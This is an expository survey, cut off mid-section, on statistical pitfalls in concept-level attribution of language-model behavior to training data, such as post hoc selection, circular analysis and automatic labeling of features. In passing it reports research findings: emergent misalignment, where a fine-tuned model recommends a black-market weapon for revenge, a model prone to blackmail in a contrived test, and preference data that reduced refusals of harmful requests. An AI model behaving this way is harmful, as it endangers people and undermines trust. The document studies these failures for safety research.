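# Post hoc clustering and labeling errors in concept-level attribution of model behavior to training data

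## What it means to attribute a behavior to a concept in the training data

Concept-level attribution explains a model's behavior by a theme, trait or feature that many training documents share, instead of by single documents. For example, it might claim that a chatbot flatters people because its training data is full of flattering answers. Researchers sort the training data into groups, either by clustering similar documents or by checking which features each document activates inside a language model. They then give each group a short label and look for the groups that seem to matter most for the behavior. These explanations appeal largely because they are easy to read, but they can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot from the explanation alone. An analyst may have picked a group because it happened to fit the behavior. The label, usually written by another language model, may misdescribe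 the documents. Sometimes the documents affect the behavior through their format or tone, while the label names their subject.

The term "concept-level attribution" appears in work on image generation. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pencil drawing of Pikachu. Methods that attribute the whole image tend to find other pencil drawings, but the character's owner wants to know which images the model learned Pikachu from. With language models, the concept is more often a trait such as sycophancy or a habit such as refusal, which nobody can point to in the output as they could to Pikachu.

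### Training stages, directions and groups

Much of this work looks at post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that can continue any text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simple form of preference training in which each step raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. A full recipe combines several stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the order for the open model OLMo 2 as SFT, DPO and then two rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, points out that preference training can improve a model overall and still weaken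 a safeguard in a particular context. Someone who finds such a change will want to know which data caused it.

Inside the model, every text turns into a long list of numbers at each layer, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a direction in that space that separates texts with some trait from texts without it. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had a language model write answers that would score very high or very low on a behavior, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart. They then scored each training document $x$ by

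$$s(x) = \hat{w}^\top (h(x) - \mu)$$

where $h(x)$ is the document's average activation, $\mu$ is the average over all training documents, and $\hat{w}$ is the fitted direction scaled to length 1. A persona vector is a simpler direction for a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as a difference in means: the average activation of answers that show the trait, minus the average of answers that do not.

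Unlike a probe, which requires someone to name the trait first, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features that have no names. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few feature directions out of a large stock, often many thousands. The usual way to label a feature, which the research group EleutherAI describes, is to show a language model some texts on which the feature is active and have it write an explanation. *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, a 2026 paper on post-training data, does this on a small scale. Its SAE has only 32 features, about five of them active on any response, and GPT-5 wrote each label from the 15 responses on which the feature was most active.

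Text embeddings make it possible to group documents without the attributed model. An embedding model compresses each document into one vector and is meant to place documents with similar meanings close together. A clustering method then puts neighboring documents into the same group. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an embedding can place a text closer to one that shares its words than to a true paraphrase.

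### From single documents to concepts

The older approach scores documents one at a time, and its standard tool is the influence function. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum shifts, and calculus gives the rate of the shift as $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient of whatever behavior $\phi$ one cares about gives the influence of $z$ on that behavior:

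$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi) = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Usually $\phi$ is the loss on one test answer, which measures how improbable the answer is under the model. A negative score means that giving $z$ more weight makes the answer more probable. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so with 10,000 training examples, a score of −50 predicts that removal raises the loss by 0.005. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) omits the minus sign from the formula because it considers the effect of removing $z$, so readers need to know which convention a paper follows to interpret its scores.

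The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction there. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. In practice, the formula therefore approximates a constrained adjustment around the existing model (the "proximal Bregman response"). *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists this as a weakness of the method because most people read an influence score as describing actual retraining.

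Researchers had two reasons for moving to concepts. One is that a test answer consists of particular words, and the gradient of its loss reflects all of them, so documents that share those words tend to score high regardless of what the analyst wanted to study. Sindlinger and colleagues raise the more general concern that a high score may come from another feature that co-occurs with the property of interest. When they traced facts such as Paris being the capital of France in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences per fact named only one of the fact's two entities.

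The other reason is that some behaviors have no small set of responsible examples. Rosser and Lee found this for most of the broad assistant habits they tried to filter out of OLMo 3. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* reports something similar for image models, where a concept survived the removal of its 10,000 top-scoring images. This can happen when examples are redundant. If 500 documents all teach the same habit, removing any one leaves 499 that still teach it, so each document has an influence near zero even though together they are entirely responsible.

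Redundancy is a reason to score groups of training examples rather than single ones. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sorts a pretraining corpus into bins by topic and adds up the signed influence in each bin. But adding up 500 scores near zero still gives a small number, so a summed score can miss redundancy just as single scores do. And if a behavior draws on the whole dataset, no group is especially responsible for it, but a method that always returns a top group will still return one.

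### The Concept Influence formula

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, deal with the problem of shared words by changing the query. They take a direction $v$ at some layer, either a probe or an SAE feature, and measure how strongly a text activates it: $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation at that layer. Then they put this activation where the test loss used to be:

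$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

A positive score now means that more weight on $z$ strengthens the concept on the test text. (Kowal and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, but the steps below give the right sign only if it is kept.) The score still depends on the test text, which in their experiments consists of the fine-tuned model's own answers that a judge model rated highest on the trait.

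The full formula is slow, and much of the paper's interest lies in what remains after one strips it down. By the chain rule, the gradient of the concept activation is $J_{\text{test}}^\top v$, and the gradient of the training loss is $J_{\text{train}}^\top g$. The Jacobian $J$ describes how the layer's activations on a text respond to each parameter, and $g$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations themselves. The first simplification drops the Hessian by setting $H = I$, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction:

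$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top\, g = -v^\top M g$$

Next, drop the Jacobians by setting the matrix $M$ to the identity as well:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^\top g$$

This is a strong assumption. It means that when training moves the activation on the training document, the activation on the test text moves the same way by the same amount. It also removes the test text from the formula, so the score now depends only on the training document and the direction $v$.

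The vector $-g$ points the way the activation would have to move for the training answer to become more probable. Kowal and colleagues replace it with something cheaper, the difference between the activation on the training answer $y$ and the activation on the answer $y'$ that the model gives already. The result is the projection difference, which earlier work on persona vectors had introduced on other grounds:

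$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \propto v^\top [a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$$

This replacement is plausible but is not an algebraic identity, since the two vectors may point in different directions. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the dot product $v^\top a(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call the Vector Filter.

The last simplification can reverse a ranking. Suppose two training answers are scored along a direction for flattery. The first scores 3.0, and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 2.8. The second scores 1.5, and the model's own answer to that prompt scores 0. The dot product ranks the first training answer higher, 3.0 to 1.5, but the projection difference ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 0.2. The projection difference seems to give the better guess, because the model would learn little flattery from an answer that scores only slightly higher than its own.

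In tests by Kowal and colleagues on 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference 142 and the dot product 57. The faster scores are also informative. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used dot products of this sort to predict, without any training, how DPO would change the values a model expresses. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the measured changes. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* adapts the idea to preference pairs by subtracting the activation of the rejected answer from that of the accepted one and comparing the result with a vector for the change in behavior.

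A dot product measures how the model represents a document before fine-tuning. In Kowal and colleagues' data, the vector-based scores mostly agree better with one another than with influence functions. They conclude that the two families measure different notions of influence, and that the vector-based scores don't account for what would happen if the document were removed.

### A question about revenge

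Kowal and colleagues also use SAE features to form groups, and their example shows how many parts such an explanation has. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the Misaligned Opinions dataset. Half of its answers are benign, mostly refusals to take sides on political survey questions. The other half contain strong biases, invented statistics and conspiracy theories. Training on narrow data like this can produce emergent misalignment, which is harmful behavior well outside the topic of the data. When asked how to get revenge on someone, the fine-tuned model recommended a black-market weapon, with asides about identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws.

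To explain the answer, Kowal and colleagues computed an influence score for every training document. They ran the documents through a second model from Google's Gemma family and recorded which SAE features were active at layer 20. The documents on which a feature is active form a group, and a document can belong to many groups. They ranked the features by the total influence of their documents and read the labels. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups had labels about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence and a direction for the trait "evil", the top groups had labels about slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, criminality and critique of society, and nearly all their influence came from the misaligned half of the data. Kowal and colleagues take this as a sign that Concept Influence finds what matters for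 the behavior.

That may be right, but the words "slavery and race relations" depend on two models other than Qwen, which produced the behavior. The features belong to Gemma, so the groups reflect distinctions that Gemma makes and that Qwen may or may not share. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists the top feature's label word for word under Gemma-2-9B-IT (the paper has "Gemma-3-9B") and credits the label to gpt-4o-mini. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page traces the labeling method to OpenAI's work on using language models to explain neurons. The catalogue's sample texts come from the Pile, a general text collection, so the label describes what the feature picks out there, not in Misaligned Opinions.

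Neuronpedia also lists three labels for this feature from other language models: "Follows a period", "race and culture contrasts", and one from GPT-5 about strongly opinionated, value-laden assertions. The GPT-5 label would explain the result well, because opinionated assertion is roughly how the two halves of the dataset differ. If that label is right, the finding is that opinionated answers taught the model to give worse answers, which is believable and has little to do with slavery.

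The list from ordinary influence functions has a similar problem. Kowal and colleagues present its labels as generic concepts that the query mentions, yet neither the question nor the answer mentions taxes or food. The tax feature is probably the one that Neuronpedia labels "terms related to tax relief and exemptions", and Neuronpedia's other labels for it describe exemption from penalties or obligations in general. An answer that dismisses checks and legal worries could well activate such a feature. The labels may therefore explain part of the contrast between a method that finds meaning and one that finds stray words.

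The slavery feature is active on 0.947 percent of the tokens in Neuronpedia's sample. If one active token puts a document in the feature's group, and active tokens fall at random, about 85 percent of 200-token documents would belong to the group. Active tokens bunch together in real text, so the true share is lower, but the group could still be much broader than its label suggests.

Kowal and colleagues also report that the top feature under Concept Influence scores nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature under influence functions. The two scores are not comparable because they are in different units. The Concept Influence score is the derivative of an activation, while the influence function score is the derivative of a loss. The Concept Influence score is also proportional to the length of $v$. If $v$ were 2,000 times shorter, every Concept Influence score would shrink by the same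 factor and the ratio would drop to about 1, but the ranking of documents and features would not change. Fixing the length of $v$ at 1 would not make the scores comparable, because the scale of activations is unrelated to the scale of the loss.

Some scores do not depend on scale. Park and colleagues normalize their gradients so that constant factors drop out, and Goodfire uses cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1 regardless of the vectors' length. Kowal and colleagues give a fairer comparison in their appendix, where the top 20 percent of features cover 70 percent of the training examples under Concept Influence and about 50 percent under influence functions. Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because ranking by total influence can favor features that are active on many documents.

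### Four premises in one claim

The claim that concept C in the training data caused behavior B contains four premises:

1. The group did not come out on top merely because someone searched many groups for one that fits B.
2. The label C is true of the documents in the group.
3. The group causes B, so that B would change if one altered these documents and trained again.
4. The group causes B because of C, and not because of something else its documents have in common.

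An argument that depends on all four premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent.

Post hoc selection undermines the premise about searching. The Gemma SAE has 16,384 features, and if one in a thousand would look relevant to violent revenge by chance, an analyst has about 16 false leads to choose from. Confirmation bias makes this worse, because a reader who knows the behavior will find almost any grim label fitting and can easily accept it without checking. Kowal and colleagues introduce SAE groups partly because reading top-ranked documents invites confirmation bias. Grouping spares the analyst that reading, but someone still has to judge whether the labels fit the behavior.

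Errors in automatic labeling undermine the premise that the label is true of the group. Some of these errors are visible in advance. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces refusals to a feature labeled as concerning requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups, but marks the feature as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Such a label can be true of only part of the labeled group. Even a label with a high score can be wrong, because it may predict where a feature is active on the tested texts but not on others. This is a typical interpretability illusion, an explanation that looks right on the evidence inspected but fails elsewhere. When the failure appears only after someone intervenes on the model or its data, the illusion concerns the causal premise instead.

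Influence scores and dot products are only estimates or hints of causation, so the premise that the group causes B has to be tested by retraining. Kowal and colleagues ran such a test and found that filtering by the top concepts changed the model's "evil" score more under Concept Influence than under influence functions. This supports the causal premise for their groups but not the labels, because deleting a group has the same effect on the model whether it is called "slavery and race relations" or "opinionated assertions".

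A behavior attributed to C may instead come from the surface style of the documents. Documents that share a topic can also share a tone, a length or an origin, and removing the documents removes all of these together. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a version of Google's Gemini, trained only with SFT, that was prone to confusion about dates and, in a contrived test scenario, to blackmail. For these behaviors, dropping certain small sets of prompts from the training data did not help, but having a different teacher model write the answers to those prompts made the behavior go away. Labeling the prompts by topic would not have explained the behavior, because what mattered was which model had written the answers.

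## Choosing the cluster or feature after seeing the behavior

Post hoc selection means choosing a feature, a group or a number of clusters after looking at the behavior it should explain. Nearly everyone who works with a large SAE does this, since nobody reads through 16,384 labels without a behavior in mind. This becomes a problem when the analyst selects a feature by its score and then presents the same score as evidence for the feature, because the highest of many scores will be high even if they are all noise.

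Ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst chose the hypothesis before seeing the data. Let $T_j(D)$ be the score of feature $j$ on the data $D$, such as how closely the feature's activity on each training document tracks that document's influence on the behavior. If the analyst chose the feature before looking at $D$, standard tables give the probability of a score at least that high by chance. If the analyst used $D$ to choose the feature, the reported score is $T_{j(D)}(D)$, where $j(D)$ is the chosen feature. This score tends to be higher, and the standard tables no longer apply to it.

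Exploration is still legitimate. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, argues that their advantage lies in listing concepts nobody had thought of, because simpler methods already work well on known ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the features that best predict some target, such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model describe each feature. The paper rightly calls these descriptions hypotheses. Because the clicks helped to select the features, testing the hypotheses requires headlines that were not used in the selection. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) trains the SAE on an outside corpus, so its features exist before anyone looks at the texts under study, and then runs formal tests across the whole set of features.

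### The best of many features

Suppose an SAE has 131,072 features ($2^{17}$) and an analyst computes a z-score for each, measuring its association with some behavior. Suppose also that no feature has anything to do with the behavior, so that the z-scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The chance that all of them fall below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^{131{,}072}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single draw does. Setting this to one half gives the median of the largest score:

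$$1-\Phi(z) \approx \frac{\ln 2}{131{,}072} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{-6}, \qquad z \approx 4.4$$

A single feature named in advance would score 4.4 or higher by chance about once in 190,000 tries. Here, the highest-scoring feature typically reaches 4.4 even when there is no real effect to find. The twentieth-best feature would still score about 3.6, and about 177 features would score above 3. If one label in a hundred sounds relevant to the behavior, one or two of those 177 features will also have a label that seems to fit.

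The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent, the analyst would need a z-score of about 4.95. A milder approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features selected. Real SAE features are correlated, so 131,072 of them amount to fewer independent tests, but even with only 10,000 independent tests, the largest null score is still typically 3.8.

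Retesting the top-scoring feature on new documents quickly shows whether its score was due to chance. If the feature has no real association, its expected z-score on those documents is zero, however high it scored the first time.

### Cluster counts and thresholds

Clustering involves fewer candidates but more hidden choices. An analyst might sort the documents into 10, 20, 50 and 100 groups and keep whichever version gives the clearest explanation. If the analyst applies a Bonferroni correction within each version, each has about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the four versions were independent, the chance of a false alarm in at least one would be about 18 percent. The versions overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still above 5 percent. A reader who sees only the 50-group version cannot know that the analyst tried three others.

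The same goes for the activation threshold at which a document counts as a member of a feature's group, and for the choice of layer, SAE or embedding model. It is reasonable to vary these, but if researchers vary them until the result looks good, a valid correction for multiple comparisons would have to count the discarded runs.

### Using the same data twice

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, because a brain scan yields around 100,000 measurement sites, called voxels, and researchers usually want to discuss only a few. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call the error double dipping, meaning the use of the same data both to choose what to analyze and to analyze it. The analysis is circular if its result would depend on the selection even if there were no real effect.

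Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how using test data to choose voxels can inflate a classifier's accuracy. They scanned the brains of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, they kept the voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. Then they trained a simple classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. It identified the person's task more than 90 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Random numbers in place of the scans gave equivalent results, because the test runs had already helped to choose the voxels. When the researchers chose the voxels from separate data, accuracy at identifying the task fell to chance for both the random numbers and the real scans. With the real scans, the classifier could still identify the type of object about 75 percent of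 the time.

This mistake is easy to repeat with an SAE. Someone might use every training document to pick the 50 features that best separate harmful documents from harmless ones, then report the cross-validated accuracy of a classifier built on them. The cross-validation protects against overfitting the classifier's weights, but not against overfitting the choice of features, because that choice already used the held-out documents.

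In a second simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a truly active region, which responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located it by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, and then used the same data to compare A with B. The second comparison was significant at the 5 percent level in 20 of 100 runs, about four times as often as it should have been. Correcting the search did not prevent these false positives, because noise that favored A had helped voxels qualify for the region. By analogy, an analyst who picks a group for its strong influence on cruelty should not use the same scores to argue that the group affects cruelty more than rudeness.

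Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 papers and could not tell for another 20. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because the distorted result is often a side issue and the distortion can be small.

### Two clusters from one population

The purest case of circularity is a test of whether clusters differ in the very thing that defined them. Draw 200 numbers from one standard normal distribution and split them at the median. The upper half averages about 0.80 and the lower half about −0.80, and each half has a standard deviation of about 0.60. A t-test between the halves gives

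$$t \approx \frac{0.80-(-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{1/100+1/100}} \approx 19$$

If numbers from a single population are split into a high half and a low half, a t-test comparing the halves will typically give a t-statistic above 2, which usually counts as significant. The result wrongly suggests that there are two populations. Clustering algorithms make the same kind of split in many dimensions. An analyst who clusters training documents by their embeddings will always find that the clusters differ in their embeddings, so even a highly significant difference is no evidence that the data contains two kinds of document.

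Splitting the sample does not fix the problem, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. In the example above, one could use 100 of the numbers to find the cut, which will lie near zero, and keep the other 100 for the test. Although the test numbers have no influence on the cut, their own values still determine their groups, because the only way to assign them is by which side of the cut they fall on. The new groups therefore differ just as much as the old ones, and with 50 numbers in each, $t$ is about 13. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) makes the same point for k-means.

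Selective inference corrects the test by changing the comparison. An ordinary p-value is the share of all null data sets that would show a difference at least as large as the observed one. Gao and colleagues count only the null data sets that would have produced the same two clusters. To identify these, they move the two clusters in the actual data closer together or farther apart and work out at which distances the algorithm would still return them. In one of their examples, the cluster averages are 4 units apart, and the algorithm returns the same clusters whenever the distance is at least 2.8. The observed distance of 4 is therefore compared only with distances of at least 2.8, among which it is much less unusual.

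The method has less power and relies on some strong assumptions. The basic version requires normally distributed data whose noise has the same known variance in every dimension, which document embeddings are unlikely to satisfy. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) develops a version for individual features, which is closer to what someone naming a cluster needs, since the name usually comes from a few features on which the cluster stands out.

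Data thinning splits each observation instead of the sample. If $x$ is normal with known noise variance $\sigma^2$, one draws extra noise $w$ with the same variance and forms $x_1 = x + w$ and $x_2 = x - w$. Both have the same mean as $x$, and they are independent because their covariance is $\sigma^2 - \sigma^2 = 0$. One can then form clusters from $x_1$ and test them on $x_2$. In the median example, a group with high values of $x_1$ does not tend to have high values of $x_2$, so the spurious difference disappears. If $w$ has the wrong variance, $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay correlated and some of the circularity returns.

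### When held-out data does work

Attribution studies, by contrast, usually group documents by their text and then compare the groups on an outcome, such as influence on a behavior. A held-out sample does help here, because the analyst can assign a new document to a group without looking at its influence score.

Suppose an analyst sorts half of the documents into 50 groups by embedding and picks the group with the highest average influence. If the groups are unrelated to influence, that group's z-score will typically be about 2.2. The analyst then assigns the other half to the same groups by text alone and tests only the chosen group. Its expected z-score in this half is zero, so a test at the 5 percent level will give a false positive only 5 percent of the time. The groups will still differ in their embeddings, as in the median example, but the analyst is not testing that difference.

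Near-copies of a document, and documents written from one template, need to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the second half will partly repeat the noise of the first. Influence scores also depend on the test answers, so if both halves use the same 50 flattering answers as the query, any oddity in those answers will affect both sets of scores. A full check would hold out some of the test answers too.

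### Running the analysis where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis flagged several voxels as predictive of the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had not corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this example to neural networks. It defines a dead salmon narrowly, as an explanation that a full analysis returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

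A simple example is a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some components of this network's activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at $p < 0.05$, but a correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations. A harder case involves probes trained on 1,000 review sentences. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT. But probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies also did well, and the results for the trained model were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. A random network still passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, which is probably enough to guess its sentiment. The probes' accuracy on the trained model is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

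The proposed test is to repeat the analysis on $B$ null systems and count how often a null result matches or beats the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null results at least as strong as the real one}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, so the real result has to beat all 20 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

Researchers could run the same kind of test on a concept-level explanation without any retraining. They would shuffle the influence scores among the training documents, so that no group has a real connection with the behavior, then again add up the scores in each group, rank the groups and collect the top labels. A reader who does not know which list is real would then compare the real list with the shuffled ones. If the shuffled labels seem to fit the behavior about as well, the fit of the real labels is weak evidence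 for the explanation. Shuffling would also expose groups that rank high only because they contain many documents, since those would often stay near the top.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. It also argues that false positives from luck are the easier problem, and that the deeper one is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Overlapping groups have this deeper problem. If nearly all documents that activate a feature for slavery also activate one for opinionated assertion, the two groups will have similar scores on both old and new data, and correcting for multiple comparisons cannot distinguish between them.

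### Knockoffs for SAE features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate by giving every feature a fake competitor. A knockoff is an artificial variable that imitates a feature's correlations with the other features. Its construction ignores the outcome, so it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the real features contain. One regression then uses the real features and the knockoffs together, and each feature gets the score

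$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is its own coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its knockoff. A feature with nothing to contribute is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to win. The number of features with scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless features have scores above $t$. The procedure chooses the smallest cutoff $t$ at which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

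where $q$ is the permitted false discovery rate.

The experiment used an SAE with 32,768 features on a middle layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar first narrowed the features to the 512 with the highest average activation. This selection is harmless because it ignores the labels. With $q = 0.1$ the cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158, since $(1+11)/129$ is about 0.09 and a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

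Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the highly active features carry information about sentiment and three quarters do not. Only the first claim is supported. Knockoffs limit false positives but not misses, so a feature that falls short of the cutoff may still carry a weaker signal. They also test whether a feature adds information that the other features lack, so two features that carry the same information about sentiment can both fail.

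The guarantee limits the share of false features to 10 percent on average over many repetitions, so more than 10 percent of these particular 129 features could be false. It also depends on knockoffs that imitate the features faithfully. Enkhbayar draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which cannot closely imitate a feature that is exactly zero on most texts, as SAE features often are. The third-ranked feature, for example, is active on only 5.2 percent of the inputs. The paper reports a classifier accuracy of 77.4 percent on the training data, which is not an independent check. A stronger check would test whether the 129 features still predict sentiment in reviews that were not used to select them. Even then, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, the result would show an association, not causation.

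### Concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made what may be the most ambitious use so far of concept selection on training data. They wanted to predict what preference training would teach a model before running it. Their data was Dolci, the public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3, and their main model was Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning.

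They grouped SAE features that tend to be active together into 814 feature clusters, each standing for a concept, and sorted the preference pairs into 512 data clusters. For pair $i$ and feature cluster $m$, let $c_{im}$ and $r_{im}$ be the activity of the feature cluster's features on the accepted and the rejected answer. They formed the data clusters from the sums $c_{im} + r_{im}$, which reflect what the two answers are about but not which one was accepted. They tested a signed score only after forming the data clusters. This score is roughly the share of the feature cluster's features that appear only in the accepted answer, minus the share that appear only in the rejected one. For each combination of data cluster and concept, they compared the average signed score inside the data cluster with the average outside it.

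Bhalla and colleagues separated the sum from the difference to avoid circularity. If they had clustered the pairs by signed scores, the clusters would have differed in those scores automatically, just as the two halves of a normal distribution have different means. The separation helps a great deal, but some bias can remain. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that selecting on A + B can bias a test of A − B when one of the two is noisier. The covariance of $c + r$ and $c - r$ equals the variance of $c$ minus the variance of $r$. Suppose a concept's activity has variance 2 in accepted answers and 1 in rejected ones, and the two are independent. Then a data cluster whose total activity is 3 units above average has an expected difference about 1 unit above average. The asymmetry would be real, but it would reflect a pattern across the whole dataset rather than a special preference in that cluster.

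The description of the tests includes no Bonferroni correction or control of the false discovery rate, although there are 512 × 814 = 416,768 combinations. Instead, Bhalla and colleagues divide the data into two halves and keep the combinations whose effect has the same sign in both. A combination with no real effect passes this filter half the time. They also rank combinations by the smaller of the two half-sample effects, which is stricter than the filter. Even so, the best of 416,768 independent null combinations would typically reach a z-score of about 3.1 in both halves. The ranking also uses the raw size of the effect, which favors small clusters because their averages are noisier. The smallest data cluster has 28 pairs and the median one has 401, so an average in the smallest is nearly four times as uncertain.

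With so much data, real effects can be far stronger than this, and most of the top of the list is probably not noise. Bhalla and colleagues present the list as hypotheses and test them by training, which few others have done at this scale. They trained the model with DPO on Dolci, sampled answers before and after, and measured how much each concept had changed. Their predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation across concepts ($R^2 = 0.9$). A variant that starts from clusters of prompt features reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. They attribute the lower figure to the rarity of many of its prompt clusters, which cover only about 0.1 percent of the data.

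These numbers are impressive, but they confirm only part of the explanation. The prompts came from Dolci, so the test does not show how far the changes extend to other prompts. The same SAE supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so a mislabeled concept could score perfectly. The agreement is also only about which concepts change, and it would look the same if data outside the top-ranked cluster caused the change.

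Other checks use evidence from outside the SAE. One of the procedure's findings was that Dolci contains many pairs in which the accepted answer complies with an unsafe request, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues also tested four narrower predictions, including flattery in answers to physics questions and invented links in answers about sensitive topics, and all four behaviors increased. However, they had picked these from what they call their "most interesting and egregious results", so the four successes do not give the success rate for the whole list. Testing a random sample from the top hundred would give an estimate of that rate.

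Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents the same work to a wider audience, also validates the procedure on a planted fault. The researchers added goblins to some of the training answers, and the trained model then mentioned them in about half of its responses. The procedure found the fault, which shows that it can detect a strong effect but doesn't measure false alarms. To measure those, one could swap the accepted and rejected answers at random in each pair and run the procedure again. The data clusters would stay the same, because they depend only on each pair's sum, and anything that then ranked at the top would be noise.

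### If an intervention follows

Post hoc selection arguably doesn't matter if someone goes on to intervene, because the experiment tests a hypothesis the same way however the analyst found it. By this argument, if removing a group of documents and retraining makes the behavior disappear, it hardly matters that the analyst found the group by searching through 131,072 features.

This is largely right, and it is the best reason not to require heavy statistics during exploration. But the intervention has to be independent of the search, so the analyst must fix the group and the predicted change before seeing the result, and measure the behavior on prompts that were not used to choose the group. Retraining also needs a control, such as removing an equally large group that ranked low, because removing any thousand documents changes a model somewhat. The change also has to exceed the variation between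 training runs that differ only in their random seed.

The number of attempts also matters. Someone who uses retraining to test ten groups that have no effect, each at the 5 percent level, has about a 40 percent chance of at least one apparent success. If they publish only that success, they have selected the intervention post hoc instead of the feature. Enkhbayar makes the same point about tests that alter features inside a model, where 512 uncorrected interventions are as open to false positives as 512 uncorrected correlations. Retraining takes so much compute that few people will try 512 groups, but for the same reason they may be tempted to try two or three and stop at the first that works.

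An intervention can also fail to eliminate a behavior when the selected cluster is real. Bhalla and colleagues found a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. The accepted answers contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. They filtered out the examples that matched the relevant patterns and trained again, but DPO still increased the behavior somewhat. They then found a much larger cluster of the same kind in the data for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage that their search of the preference pairs had not covered. They guess that the model had already learned the habit there, and that other fan fiction among the preference pairs was enough to strengthen it.

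## How automatically written feature labels go wrong

An analyst can choose a feature fairly and still describe it wrongly. A large SAE has too many features for people to read the texts that activate each one, so most labels come from a language model that was given at most a few dozen short excerpts.

### How a feature gets its label

The usual procedure goes back to 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model explain the neurons of another. A neuron is one of a model's own units. The steps are the same for SAE features:

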